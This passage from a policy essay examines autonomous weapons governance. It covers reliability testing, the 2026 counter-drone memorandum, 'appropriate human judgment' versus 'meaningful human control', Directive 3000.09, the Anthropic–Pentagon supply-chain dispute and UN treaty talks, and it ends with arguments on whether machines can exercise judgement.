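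The directive requires rapid reprogramming, which helps against such tricks, but each fix produces a new version of the software, and earlier clean trials are weaker evidence about it. Engineers can rerun the old tests overnight, but if they tune the software until it passes them, they need new cases to learn how it handles anything else. The directive encourages simulation, which makes three million trials practical. But the bound then applies only to the simulated world, and a simulator without harvesters has the same gap as a test range without them.

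### Standards with and without a number

Under STANAG 4187, NATO's safety standard for fuzes, the chance that a fuze arms or fires before its crew deliberately starts the arming sequence must not exceed one in a million. Proving this by testing complete fuzes would take about three million of them, so engineers rely on the standard's requirement for at least two independent safety features. If each feature fails once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million. Engineers can test each feature separately and show that no single fault defeats both. This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to target selection, because two classifiers trained on similar images tend to make the same mistakes. NATO's AOP-52, a 2016 document that the US Air Force's SMC lists among its safety references, gives guidance on designing and assessing munition software.

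Britain's Defence Standard 00-056 requires the contractor to provide a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A reviewer can check whether the evidence comes from that environment, since desert trials wouldn't support a case for farmland. British practice is also to reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable, which is a matter of judgement rather than a fixed rate.

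In 2021 IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published IEEE 7001, a general standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including accident investigators, who need a record of what the system sensed and did. An assessor can check whether a drone keeps such a record. Investigators may be able to use it to explain a wrong attack, though it won't prevent the first one.

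None of these documents sets an acceptable rate of unintended engagements. One difficulty is deciding what to measure the rate against. The Patriot batteries of 2003 were wrong in 18% of their engagements but shot down only about one in 20,000 friendly flights, so they would exceed a limit of 1% per engagement but easily meet a limit of 1% per friendly flight. The acceptable rate also varies from mission to mission, as the firing threshold does.

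A single error limit for all missions may be unnecessary. For each kind of target and terrain, testers could report an upper bound on the chance that the weapon attacks a harmless vehicle, with the number of independent trials behind it. A commander could then multiply the bound by the number of harmless vehicles in the search area and judge whether the result is acceptable for that mission.

### The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026

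Testing on this scale takes time, and on 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum meant to shorten reviews of weapons and other systems that stop drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's summary. Once one armed service has reviewed a weapon's safety, the others may not review the same configuration again for the same "use case" unless a material change has brought a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals when testing supports "low or manageable risk".

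Reviewers must also treat delay as an operational risk. The news site ExecutiveGov reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. The memorandum leaves the rules for operational use unchanged and doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

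Many counter-drone systems, such as jammers that an operator aims, are not autonomous weapons. But the memorandum matters for those that are, because Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases. The decision to field these weapons therefore depends more on the safety and legal reviews.

Officials argue that the threat is changing faster than the approval process. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the task force's spokesman as saying that it would not put up with "a slow-moving bureaucracy". There is also a good statistical argument for sharing results. If the Army and the Navy each run 300 clean trials of the same weapon in comparable conditions, the combined record supports a bound of 0.5% instead of 1%. The task force had already adopted common test guidelines that require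 every evaluation to record the same core data, according to ExecutiveGov's *JIATF-401 Adopts Standard Testing Guidelines for Counter-Drone Tech*. Counting delay as a risk also corrects an omission in the hazard matrix, which grades the harm a weapon might do by accident but not the harm to a base that has no defence.

The phrase "use case" is the weak point, because a laser that is safe at a remote desert base may be dangerous beside an airport, although its hardware and purpose are the same. A careful reviewer would call the move a material change that creates a new risk. But the memorandum discourages refusal, since a reviewer who says no has to justify it in writing and may have to defend it to senior officials. "Manageable" is also vague. It isn't one of the risk levels in the MIL-STD-882E matrix, where a hazard that could kill someone never rates as low, however improbable it is.

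The ten-day target is easier to defend, because the clock starts only when the lawyers have the information they need. Ten days may be plenty for a familiar jammer. For an autonomous interceptor, producing the evidence takes longer than reviewing it, and a deadline for lawyers doesn't add any trials. The danger is that the lawyers will accept a file as complete when it contains too little evidence.

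In February 2026, before the memorandum, US border officers at Fort Bliss in Texas fired a Pentagon laser at what they took for drug cartels' drones. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The officers hadn't coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Testing whether the laser can bring down a drone would not have predicted this mistake, which depended on what else was in the sky and how people identified it.

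A later agreement between five departments addresses part of the problem. Vincent (2026) writes in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that the FAA will assess the safety risks of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace. The departments haven't published the agreement's text. In the announcement, Hegseth said his department had shown on the southern border that such defences, including lasers, "can be deployed rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation". After the balloon incident on the same border, that claim needs published test data to support it.

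Similar objections arose earlier over the rewriting of Directive 3000.09. In June, Senator Gallego's office asked the Pentagon how it would offset the risks if the new version compressed testing, and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. The presidential memorandum behind the rewrite does require tests of AI systems for security and reliability, while also demanding faster adoption, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

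Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of the counter-drone memorandum dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes changes to the lawyers' roles, but none to the ten-day target or the limit on repeat safety reviews. The original gave a deputy general counsel for unmanned-systems programmes a role in coordinating legal support and fielding reviews, and the corrected copy removes those passages. Completed legal reviews still go to the Pentagon's general counsel, but now through the task force's own legal adviser. The task force's job is to get counter-drone equipment into use quickly, so the new route puts the adviser closer to the people pressing for approval. The Pentagon didn't immediately explain the change.

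## Policy tests: appropriate human judgment and meaningful human control

Officials who approve a weapon have to ask whether people keep a large enough part in its use, as well as whether it works. The American test is whether the weapon's design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other governments, and campaigners for a treaty, ask whether people keep "meaningful human control". Both tests are standards in Kaplow's sense, because neither settles in advance how much judgement or control is enough. In practice, the tests differ most on whether decisions made before launch can be enough.

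### What each test asks

Under the American test, the Department of Defense requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise judgement, but it doesn't require anyone to judge each target. The judgement may come from a commander who never sees the drone's camera picture. According to the Congressional Research Service, it means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A separate clause obliges the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, so a brigade can still misuse a weapon whose design passes the test.

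Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapon reviews, brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The term still has no agreed definition, but a paper the group published in 2016 gives a typical one. Under that definition, the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and users must have accurate information about the weapon and the place where they use it. There must also be timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene, and people who can be held to account. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" to "judgment" because the word covers the physical act of stopping a weapon as well as the mental act of assessing it.

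Suppose the brigade commander sends drones to attack any tank of one model in a four-square-kilometre area of evacuated farmland for 30 minutes. The commander has read the test results, and a scout watched the area until launch. Then the enemy jams the radio. The attack could still pass the American test, because a well-informed person chose the type of target, the place and the time. It falls short of Article 36's version of meaningful human control once the jamming starts, because nobody can intervene.

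Having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that a weapon system passes either test. An operator who has to approve strikes by twenty drones, with a blurred picture and five seconds for each, selects every target but has no time to think, and so exercises little judgement and hardly any control.

A 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised a difficulty with demanding a chance to intervene. Soldiers have always used weapons that they can't call back, such as artillery shells. Horowitz and Scharre proposed that control is meaningful when people make informed and conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon that they have trained on. These conditions can all be met before launch, so their version of meaningful human control is close to the American test.

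A shell, however, lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, but the commander can't say which vehicle a drone will hit. It seems reasonable to require more ability to intervene when the user can predict less. Users would then need very little ability to intervene with a shell, not much with a Harpy over empty desert, and a good deal with a drone over farmland.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, defined meaningful human control more exactly in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility under which people control what they do if the process behind their action responds to reasons and is their own. They applied this theory to the whole system of people, machines and organisations that produces an attack, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

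The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. One way to check this is to ask what would happen if the facts changed. In the earlier bridge example, while the drones were in flight, the commander lost most of the reason for accepting harm to a family. If the radio works, headquarters recalls the drones and the system tracks that reason. If the radio is jammed, the drones strike anyway and the system fails to track it, unless the commander had set them to hold fire without a last-minute confirmation.

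"Tracing" requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who can understand what the system does and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Signing an order isn't enough. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers brought to ready in 2003 would probably not qualify if, as Hawley reports, the officer only meant to prepare. Anyone who understood what automatic mode would do with that order would have to be among the designers, trainers and senior commanders, and there may have been no such person.

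Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon in flight, so the two philosophers are closer to US policy than to most campaigners on when people must exercise control. They are stricter in another respect. A drone that continues its attack after the reason for it has gone would fail their test, even if the design gave a commander every opportunity to exercise judgement. The weak point of their account is the word "relevant", because no weapon responds to every reason that could matter, and someone still has to decide which ones its design may leave out.

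British policy, which the Ministry of Defence set out in June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or control through operational parameters set beforehand. The ministry also opposes weapons that lack "meaningful" human involvement throughout their life cycle. It took the word "meaningful" from the campaigners, but its policy allows much the same weapons as the American test because it accepts preset parameters.

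| Test | What it applies to | Can decisions before launch be enough? | Must someone be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The weapon's design | Yes | Not always |
| Meaningful human control, in the campaigners' usual version | Each use of the weapon | Usually not | Usually |
| Tracking and tracing | People, machines and organisations together | Yes, if the weapon still responds to the reasons that matter | Only if it would otherwise fail to respond |
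| Context-appropriate human involvement | The weapon's whole life cycle | Yes, through preset parameters | Not always |

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 applies the American test through an approval procedure. An autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes must pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, and three officials must agree at each. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

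At the first review, the officials use the design and plans to check whether people could exercise appropriate judgement when the forces plan and use the weapon as expected. They also check whether its targeting logic and intended use together account for the risk to people and things that aren't targets.

The second review requires developers to have demonstrated that the weapon, its controls, its tactics and its training together allow that judgement. Somebody must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. Suppose the brigade's drones let a commander draw a search boundary on a map. That feature might satisfy the first review, but the drones should fail the second if commanders in trials kept drawing the boundary in the wrong place.

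Four classes of weapon are exempt from these reviews, but the design duty and the testing still apply to them. The exemptions depend on what the weapon attacks and why.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that attack only tanks an operator has selected | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| The same drones with a mode for hunting any tank of one model | Yes | Autonomous and used to attack |
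| A supervised gun that protects a crewed ship or a staffed base from a mass missile attack | No | Local defence against objects |
| A supervised gun that protects a deployed uncrewed vessel from drones | No | Defence of uncrewed vehicles against objects |
| A supervised gun at a base that fires on people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel", meaning equipment |
| A device that picks out enemy drones by itself and disables them without physical force | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
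| A Harpy-like weapon that hunts radars | Yes | Autonomous and used to attack, even though the target is equipment |

The defensive exemptions are sensible on the whole because missile attacks are so fast, and Human Rights Watch accepts that such an exception may be legitimate. But it objects that the directive distinguishes weapons aimed at people from weapons aimed at objects mainly by loosening the rules for objects, while still allowing the Pentagon to approve weapons that target people.

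### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. If it did, officials could never approve an autonomous weapon, and the senior reviews would have no purpose. The Congressional Research Service states that, contrary to many news reports, US policy doesn't prohibit developing or using these weapons.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's January 2023 text contains no such rule, and a Phalanx gun in automatic mode fires without anyone's approval. Perhaps the official meant only that a person is always responsible, which is a much weaker claim. According to Just Security, there is no known report that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous weapon for attack, and no known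 direct statement from the Pentagon that it hasn't.

Outsiders can't easily check which weapons have been through senior review. Human Rights Watch cites a spokesperson's statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was by then refusing to discuss the process for any particular weapon. However, the secretary of defense must now send Congress's defence committees an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. The secretary must also tell Congress about any waiver of the senior review and, within 30 days, about any change to the directive.

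### The argument over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not make clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who will decide. On the first point, the United States had already argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". It said the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and situations, and even between functions of one weapon. According to Just Security, an American statement at the UN in 2016 had described the vagueness as deliberate.

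The United States is right that requiring a single level of human judgement would be a mistake, since missile defence leaves much less time for judgement than hunting parked tanks. But the need for flexibility doesn't explain why nobody outside the Pentagon can find out how officials apply the word "appropriate". "Excessive" harm is just as vague in humanitarian law, yet the Galić judgment shows how judges reason about it, and later courts can build on that reasoning or disagree with it. The Pentagon's senior reviewers publish nothing, though they could keep the test flexible and still describe some designs that failed it, and explain why, without naming the weapons.

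Human Rights Watch also compared the 2023 wording with the 2012 wording. The older text required measures against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", a phrase the newer text drops. A Pentagon official said at a briefing that the department wanted technical accuracy, and that the word "control" had led people to ask how it differed from judgement. This deletion seems minor, since the phrase was about intruders taking over a weapon, and other clauses still require protection against that.

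A change to the definition of "unintended engagement" matters more. In 2012 the term meant force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators had not meant to target, and now it means force "against" them. If a drone hits the right tank and the blast cuts a village's water main, the old wording covers the damage, but the new wording covers it only if the collateral damage is unacceptable. The official said the aim was to broaden the definition, but read literally, the new wording narrows it in this case.

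### American policy in 2026

In April 2026, without an announcement, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how US forces decide what to strike. Bloomberg News described the document in June, in a report that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for what happens in their area.

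The Pentagon replied that it keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the reply describes current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. The word "critical" still leaves the Pentagon some discretion, since someone has to decide which decisions are critical. Doctrine also can't approve a weapon, so an attack drone of the kind the chapter imagines would need both senior reviews or a waiver.

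The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which it defines as a succession of individuals, and for the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It criticises competitors for showing little regard for "appropriate human oversight" but never mentions human judgment, so it gives the Pentagon no instruction to keep or drop the existing test.

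The memorandum does require that AI systems be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". Read strictly, this is closer to meaningful human control than the directive's test is, because nobody can monitor a drone that has lost its radio link. Read loosely, engineers could satisfy it by correcting the software after the drones have attacked. The new directive could settle which reading applies.

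It could also settle which machines the rules cover. The current directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so a program that picks targets for other weapons may fall outside it. CSIS argues that such software makes the lethal decision and should count as an autonomous weapon when it can both select and engage targets. The data behind a strike also matters. Early in the war in Iran, US forces hit a girls' school. According to NOTUS, outdated data had reportedly labelled it a military facility. An operator who approves a strike based on a wrong label may be confident about the target but mistaken.

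In Congress, a House committee's version of the annual defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate version would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS notes that it doesn't define the phrase. If the Senate version passes, the Pentagon would still have to interpret the phrase but could no longer abandon it by rewriting its own policy.

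Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth six questions about the rewrite on 12 June. Besides his concerns about bases and civilian harm, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by software's targeting recommendations. He also asked whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He did not ask what level of judgement would be appropriate. About a week later, he told NOTUS that he had received no reply. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He expects the military to insist on reliable weapons, but would like Congress to write the human role into law.

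The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and by early December no new version had appeared publicly. The Pentagon has kept building the organisation that would use the weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. The Army has ordered faster work to field what it calls "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Unless the Pentagon has issued a new version without publishing it, developers of those weapons must still meet the 2023 test, which may soon change.

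### Anthropic and the limits a supplier may set

The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over whether a supplier may restrict how armed forces use its product. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

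Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

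Anthropic gave two reasons for its limit on weapons: the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and humans should make the final decision to use force. The first concerns current models, and better test results could overturn it. The Pentagon could fairly reply that its own testing and senior reviews exist to settle whether a weapon is reliable enough. The second doesn't depend on test results, and it is stricter than American policy because it would rule out a weapon that fires unless an operator stops it.

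The Pentagon argues that its officials answer to an elected president and to Congress, and that a company shouldn't be able to veto a use of force that the law allows. It also argues that a brigade planning an operation around a piece of software needs to know that the software won't refuse a task halfway through. CSIS similarly wants the military to own the software that directs drones, so that it doesn't depend on "CEO-level decisions". NSPM-11 later made this general policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which forces depend, or block its use. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are allowed.

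Anthropic had stated its limits openly, so the Pentagon could have declined to buy. Two courts have considered, under different laws, what the government may do beyond declining to buy. On 27 August a federal district court in California set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law in that case requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court held that this did not describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith. Judge Rita Lin also found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government.

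On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, under a 2018 procurement law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the law doesn't require a bad motive. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

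Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading is closer to the ordinary idea of a supply chain attack. The majority's reading fits the verb "manipulate" alone, but it would seem to cover nearly any safety feature a customer dislikes. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

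The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that builds in limits on weapon use, which makes such limits expensive to keep. It doesn't forbid suppliers to set them, and it doesn't decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude is reliable enough for them. The majority's reasoning about training applies less clearly to a supplier that states a limit only in its contract and leaves the model able to do the task, though NSPM-11 is meant to deal with contracts too.

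A commander can lift an order or change a software setting between flights, but can't lift a supplier's limit. That limit is still a weak restraint, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else, and NSPM-11 tells agencies to bring in advanced models from several companies. A supplier worried about reliability might achieve more by giving its error rates to the senior reviewers. They can dismiss a contract term as a company's opinion, but they would find it harder to approve a weapon despite poor test results from the people who built its software.

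### The treaty debate

Most of the governments that want a treaty favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign would ban weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and any autonomous weapon that targets people. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal if their users kept meaningful human control. The ICRC's proposal has the same structure but would ban unpredictable weapons instead of those without meaningful human control.

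The United States has opposed a ban and new binding law, and has argued for voluntary commitments. Its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support, but 58 states had endorsed its political declaration on military AI by November 2024. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2018 American paper which argued that automated identification and targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. That is a good argument against banning all autonomy in weapons, but a much weaker one against the proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, which would still allow software to help an operator tell a tractor from a tank.

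Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough to regulate autonomous weapons. China has supported a ban in principle, but in 2018 it proposed a definition that would cover only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies want such a weapon, so a ban on it would change little.

Verification is a stronger objection than any of these. If a permitted drone and a banned one differ only in a software setting, an inspector may be unable to tell them apart. States have largely respected the 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons, which also has no inspection system. But few armies thought they needed to blind people, while many think they need drones that work under jamming.

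A strike in Ukraine shows how much the reach of a ban would depend on its wording. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that investigators quoted by The New York Times concluded that operators had directed the drone to the station and its software then chose what to hit, apparently propane tanks. A ban on targeting people might not cover this drone, because its target was an object, and a ban on weapons without meaningful human control might not either, because people chose the station. The ICRC's proposed rule against using autonomous weapons where civilians are present would have forbidden the strike, though existing law already did if the station had no military use.

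The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has moved slowly towards common language. In 2019 it agreed on guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. In 2025 its Dutch chair circulated drafts that combined the rival terms into "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Outlook India reports that in September 2026 states agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. These elements are not a full definition, and they don't settle how much human control a treaty would require.

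UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in the autumn 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most others want. Its review conference ended in Geneva in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument "is still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews.

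If the group fails, the supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere and adopt it without the objectors. Governments did this for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. A separate treaty would be quicker and could be stricter, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either of the earlier two.

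## Whether a machine can exercise judgement: the arguments

American policy and the UN drafts both call for human judgement, assuming that people contribute something to an attack that software can't. Critics of autonomous weapons often support this assumption by arguing that machines have no judgement at all. Defenders of the weapons reply that software already judges some things better than soldiers do. Both sides can be right, because they often use "judgement" to mean different abilities.

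### Four senses of judgement

In its simplest sense, judgement means classifying a case. The brigade's drones do this when they label a warm shape under trees as "tank" or "other vehicle". Judgement can also mean estimating a probability, such as a 96% chance that the shape is a tank. Software can do both, and engineers can measure how well by comparing its answers with what the shapes turned out to be.

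A commander who accepts some danger to a family to save an infantry company is weighing values. As with the firing threshold, this requires a view of how bad a wrong attack is compared with how good a correct one is, and nothing troops later find on the ground will prove that view right or wrong.

People also use judgement to recognise when their categories don't fit. Suppose a crew is using an unmarked armoured vehicle to carry wounded soldiers. A classifier with the labels "tank" and "other vehicle" will pick one of them, and neither label accounts for the wounded. A person who saw stretchers going in might realise that the wounded matter more than the type of vehicle. Engineers can have the software raise an alarm when an object looks unlike anything in its training data, but this vehicle wouldn't trigger it because it looks ordinary and only its use is unusual.

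All four kinds of judgement are harder under uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from risk in 1921. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their odds, as with dice or, roughly, with traffic on a road that a scout has watched for a month. Under uncertainty, they don't know the odds and may be unable to list the outcomes, so any number they put into the threshold formula is a guess. A classifier may give a score of 0.96 both to a vehicle it has processed thousands of times and to one that has never appeared in any test, and the commander can't distinguish the two cases from the score.

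Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb sort prediction problems along similar lines in *Prediction Machines*. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, the economists think AI works best on "known knowns", where data are plentiful and people can trust the predictions. It is poorly suited to "known unknowns", such as rare events with little data, and to "unknown unknowns", which nobody has thought of. They add "unknown knowns", where the software has learned a misleading pattern and is confidently wrong. Unknown knowns are the most dangerous for a weapon, because a drone that holds fire when its confidence is low will still shoot when it is confidently wrong.

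### Three hard cases

In *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre recounts being in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2004 with a team of US Army Rangers. A girl of five or six came out of a village with two goats and walked in slow loops around the team, carrying a radio. Scharre writes that she was scouting for the Taliban. The law sets no minimum age for taking part in hostilities, and a civilian who scouts for fighters loses protection while doing so. Drone Wars' *Book review* therefore treats her as a lawful target, but adds that the soldiers had no doubt it would be wrong to kill her. The team moved away and regrouped.

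Scharre has said in interviews that a weapon designed to obey the laws of war would have shot the girl. That goes too far, because humanitarian law permits attacks without requiring them, so a weapon could obey it and hold fire. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities says that attackers should use no more force than they need, though some governments and military lawyers reject that limit. But Scharre is right that soldiers shouldn't necessarily kill everyone they may lawfully target.

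The second case is a soldier who climbs out of a trench as a drone approaches. He drops his rifle and raises one arm, but keeps the other at his side because it is broken. Attackers must spare anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, but no treaty sets a signal for surrendering to a drone. From above, he might look as if he is reaching for a grenade.

Soldiers have surrendered to drones when a person was watching. In 1991 Iraqi troops on Kuwait's Faylaka Island waved white cloth at an American reconnaissance drone that was spotting for a battleship's guns, and the operators understood that they were surrendering. Having a person in control doesn't guarantee that a surrender will be accepted. According to a US military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010, an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq saw two men trying to surrender in 2007. A military lawyer advised the crew that nobody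 can surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men.

The third case involved a missile-warning system, not an autonomous weapon. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system signalled an American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system and that ground radars hadn't confirmed the launches, but he admitted that he hadn't been sure. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

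| Sense of judgement | The girl | The soldier in the trench | Petrov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Is she herding or scouting? | Is this a surrender? | Is the flash a launch? |
| Estimating a probability | How likely is she to bring fighters? | How likely is a trick? | How likely is an attack? |
| Weighing values | Her life against the team's safety | His life against the danger to troops nearby | A needless nuclear war against a late response |
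| Recognising a poor fit | She is taking part in hostilities, but as a small child whom adults sent | His gesture is not on any list of signals | Five missiles look like neither a planned attack nor a known fault |

Petrov's case also shows why uncertainty is so troublesome. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the warning was real equal the odds of an attack before the warning, multiplied by the chance that an attack would produce such a warning and divided by the chance that a fault would. Suppose the odds of an attack that night were 1 to 100,000, and one real attack in 100 would begin with only five missiles. If the new system gave such a false warning one night in 1,000, the odds of a real attack would be

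(1/100,000) × (1/100) ÷ (1/1,000) = 1/10,000.

If it did so one night in 100 million, the same calculation would give odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a real attack. A computer could do this arithmetic at once, but the system was too new for anyone to know its false-alarm rate, so neither a computer nor Petrov had the most important number.

### Prediction by machines, judgement by people

Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay applied the economists' approach to war. According to an account from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using data to fill in missing information, so it covers classification and probability. Judgement means working out how best to act in line with one's goals and values.

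Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that good data and clear judgement become more valuable as prediction becomes easier. A brigade whose drones can classify every vehicle on a road within a second has many more possible attacks to consider, so more depends on what its commander wants and will accept. A shop that uses AI to forecast sales has plenty of past sales to learn from and a fairly clear goal, whereas in war the enemy hides and deceives, and commanders may disagree about their aims. They conclude that armies which rely more on AI will depend more on people. An enemy then has more reason to interfere with those people's judgement. The subtitle of their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), describes human judgement as both an organisational strength and "a strategic liability".

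Their division between prediction and judgement fits the girl's case. A machine could have predicted that she was reporting the team's position, and the soldiers could have believed the prediction and still held fire. Prediction matters more in the case of the soldier in the trench. The law already requires attackers to spare someone who surrenders, so people mainly have to decide how much danger to accept when the gesture is unclear. Petrov's case fits less well. He doubted the prediction itself, partly because of what he knew about nuclear strategy, which wasn't in the satellite's data.

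The border between prediction and judgement can also move. If software learned value judgements from commanders' past decisions, it could predict what a commander would decide in a new case, and no person would be making the judgement at the time. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore offer a good account of how an army should divide work between people and today's AI, but proving that judgement must always stay with humans would take a further argument.

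### Smith's "reckoning" and "judgment"

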